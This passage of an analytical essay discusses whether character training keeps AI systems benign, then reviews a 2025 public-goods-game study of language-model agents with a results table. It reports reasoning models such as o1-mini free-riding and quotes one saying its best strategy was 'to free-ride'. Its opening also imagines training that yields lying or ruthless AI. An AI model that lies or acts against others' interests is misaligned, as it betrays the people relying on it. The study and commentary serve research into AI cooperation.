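- Character training, in which developers train a model to act on a description of good character, might keep AI systems nice if it continued while they learned. One commenter thought this more than 50% likely. Byrnes replied that such training works because people who write that they will be honest usually are. If they always went on to lie, the same training would produce liars. The further a model moves from human text, he thinks, the less the method can be relied on.
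- Ruthlessness may stay within narrow limits. The chess computer Deep Blue would not have given up a pawn to save humanity, but would not have bribed a judge either, because it considered nothing beyond the board. Byrnes agreed that narrow systems can be harmless, but expects people to build broader ones.

Much of this depends on how well an AI system's character would hold up over a very long period of learning on its own, which nobody has observed. The claim about the limits of imitation is also less secure than the rest. One commenter said that a coding agent working on his research had reached conclusions no human knew. Byrnes would say that this is far short of inventing a new science, but it makes a sharp line between imitation and discovery harder to defend.

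### Cooperation among language-model agents

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a public goods game. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven were in one group, a contributor got back only 0.23 of each token it gave, while the other six gained 1.37 between them.

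Before contributing, each agent also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Giving one token as a reward added one token to another agent's total, and spending one on punishment removed three. If everybody contributed everything, each agent would finish a round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. The prompts included the rules and past results but no goal for the agents.

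The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in 2006. The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in a round if it gave five tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | not reported | 1.66 |
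| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily make models cooperate and may undermine cooperation. The table supports the first claim better than the second. The reasoning models contributed less than the others, but o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned longer. The reasoning models also differ from the rest in other ways. In addition, the researchers could afford only one run each for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, compared with five for the others. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

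Hamilton's rule would favour contributing among copies with a relatedness of 1, because the others gain 1.37 and the contributor loses 0.77. Yet agents running o1-mini mostly kept their tokens. This is unsurprising because nobody had selected o1-mini for helping its copies, and the agents saw only anonymous records of one another.

None of this is good evidence of concern for others. The tokens were of no use to anybody, so an agent could not improve anyone's welfare by contributing. In one explanation, Llama said it wanted to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", which is a self-interested motive. The researchers warn against treating the agents' behaviour as evidence of intentions or moral reasoning.

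Imitation of human text is a more likely explanation. Models learn from writing that includes both appeals to cooperate and textbook accounts of why a rational player should not cooperate. Llama's explanations resemble the appeals, while o1-mini wrote that its best strategy was "to free-ride". But the models did not simply copy human players, since every model rewarded more often than it punished and humans did the opposite.

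The prompts set no goal, so instructions could have affected the results only indirectly. When the researchers changed the rules and wording for Llama and o1-mini, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still mostly did not, so a single choice of words is unlikely to explain the difference. However, developers had already trained these models to be helpful, which may be why the models preferred rewards to punishments. The experiment did not compare models before and after that training, so it cannot separate the effect of the training from that of imitation.

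A better test of concern would follow Batson's method and separate helping from its rewards. Researchers could give an agent full credit for helping a person, then let it discover that the help never arrived. An agent that wanted only the credit would have no reason to try again. But language models are trained on many stories about people who would try again, so an agent that tried again might be imitating someone who cares.
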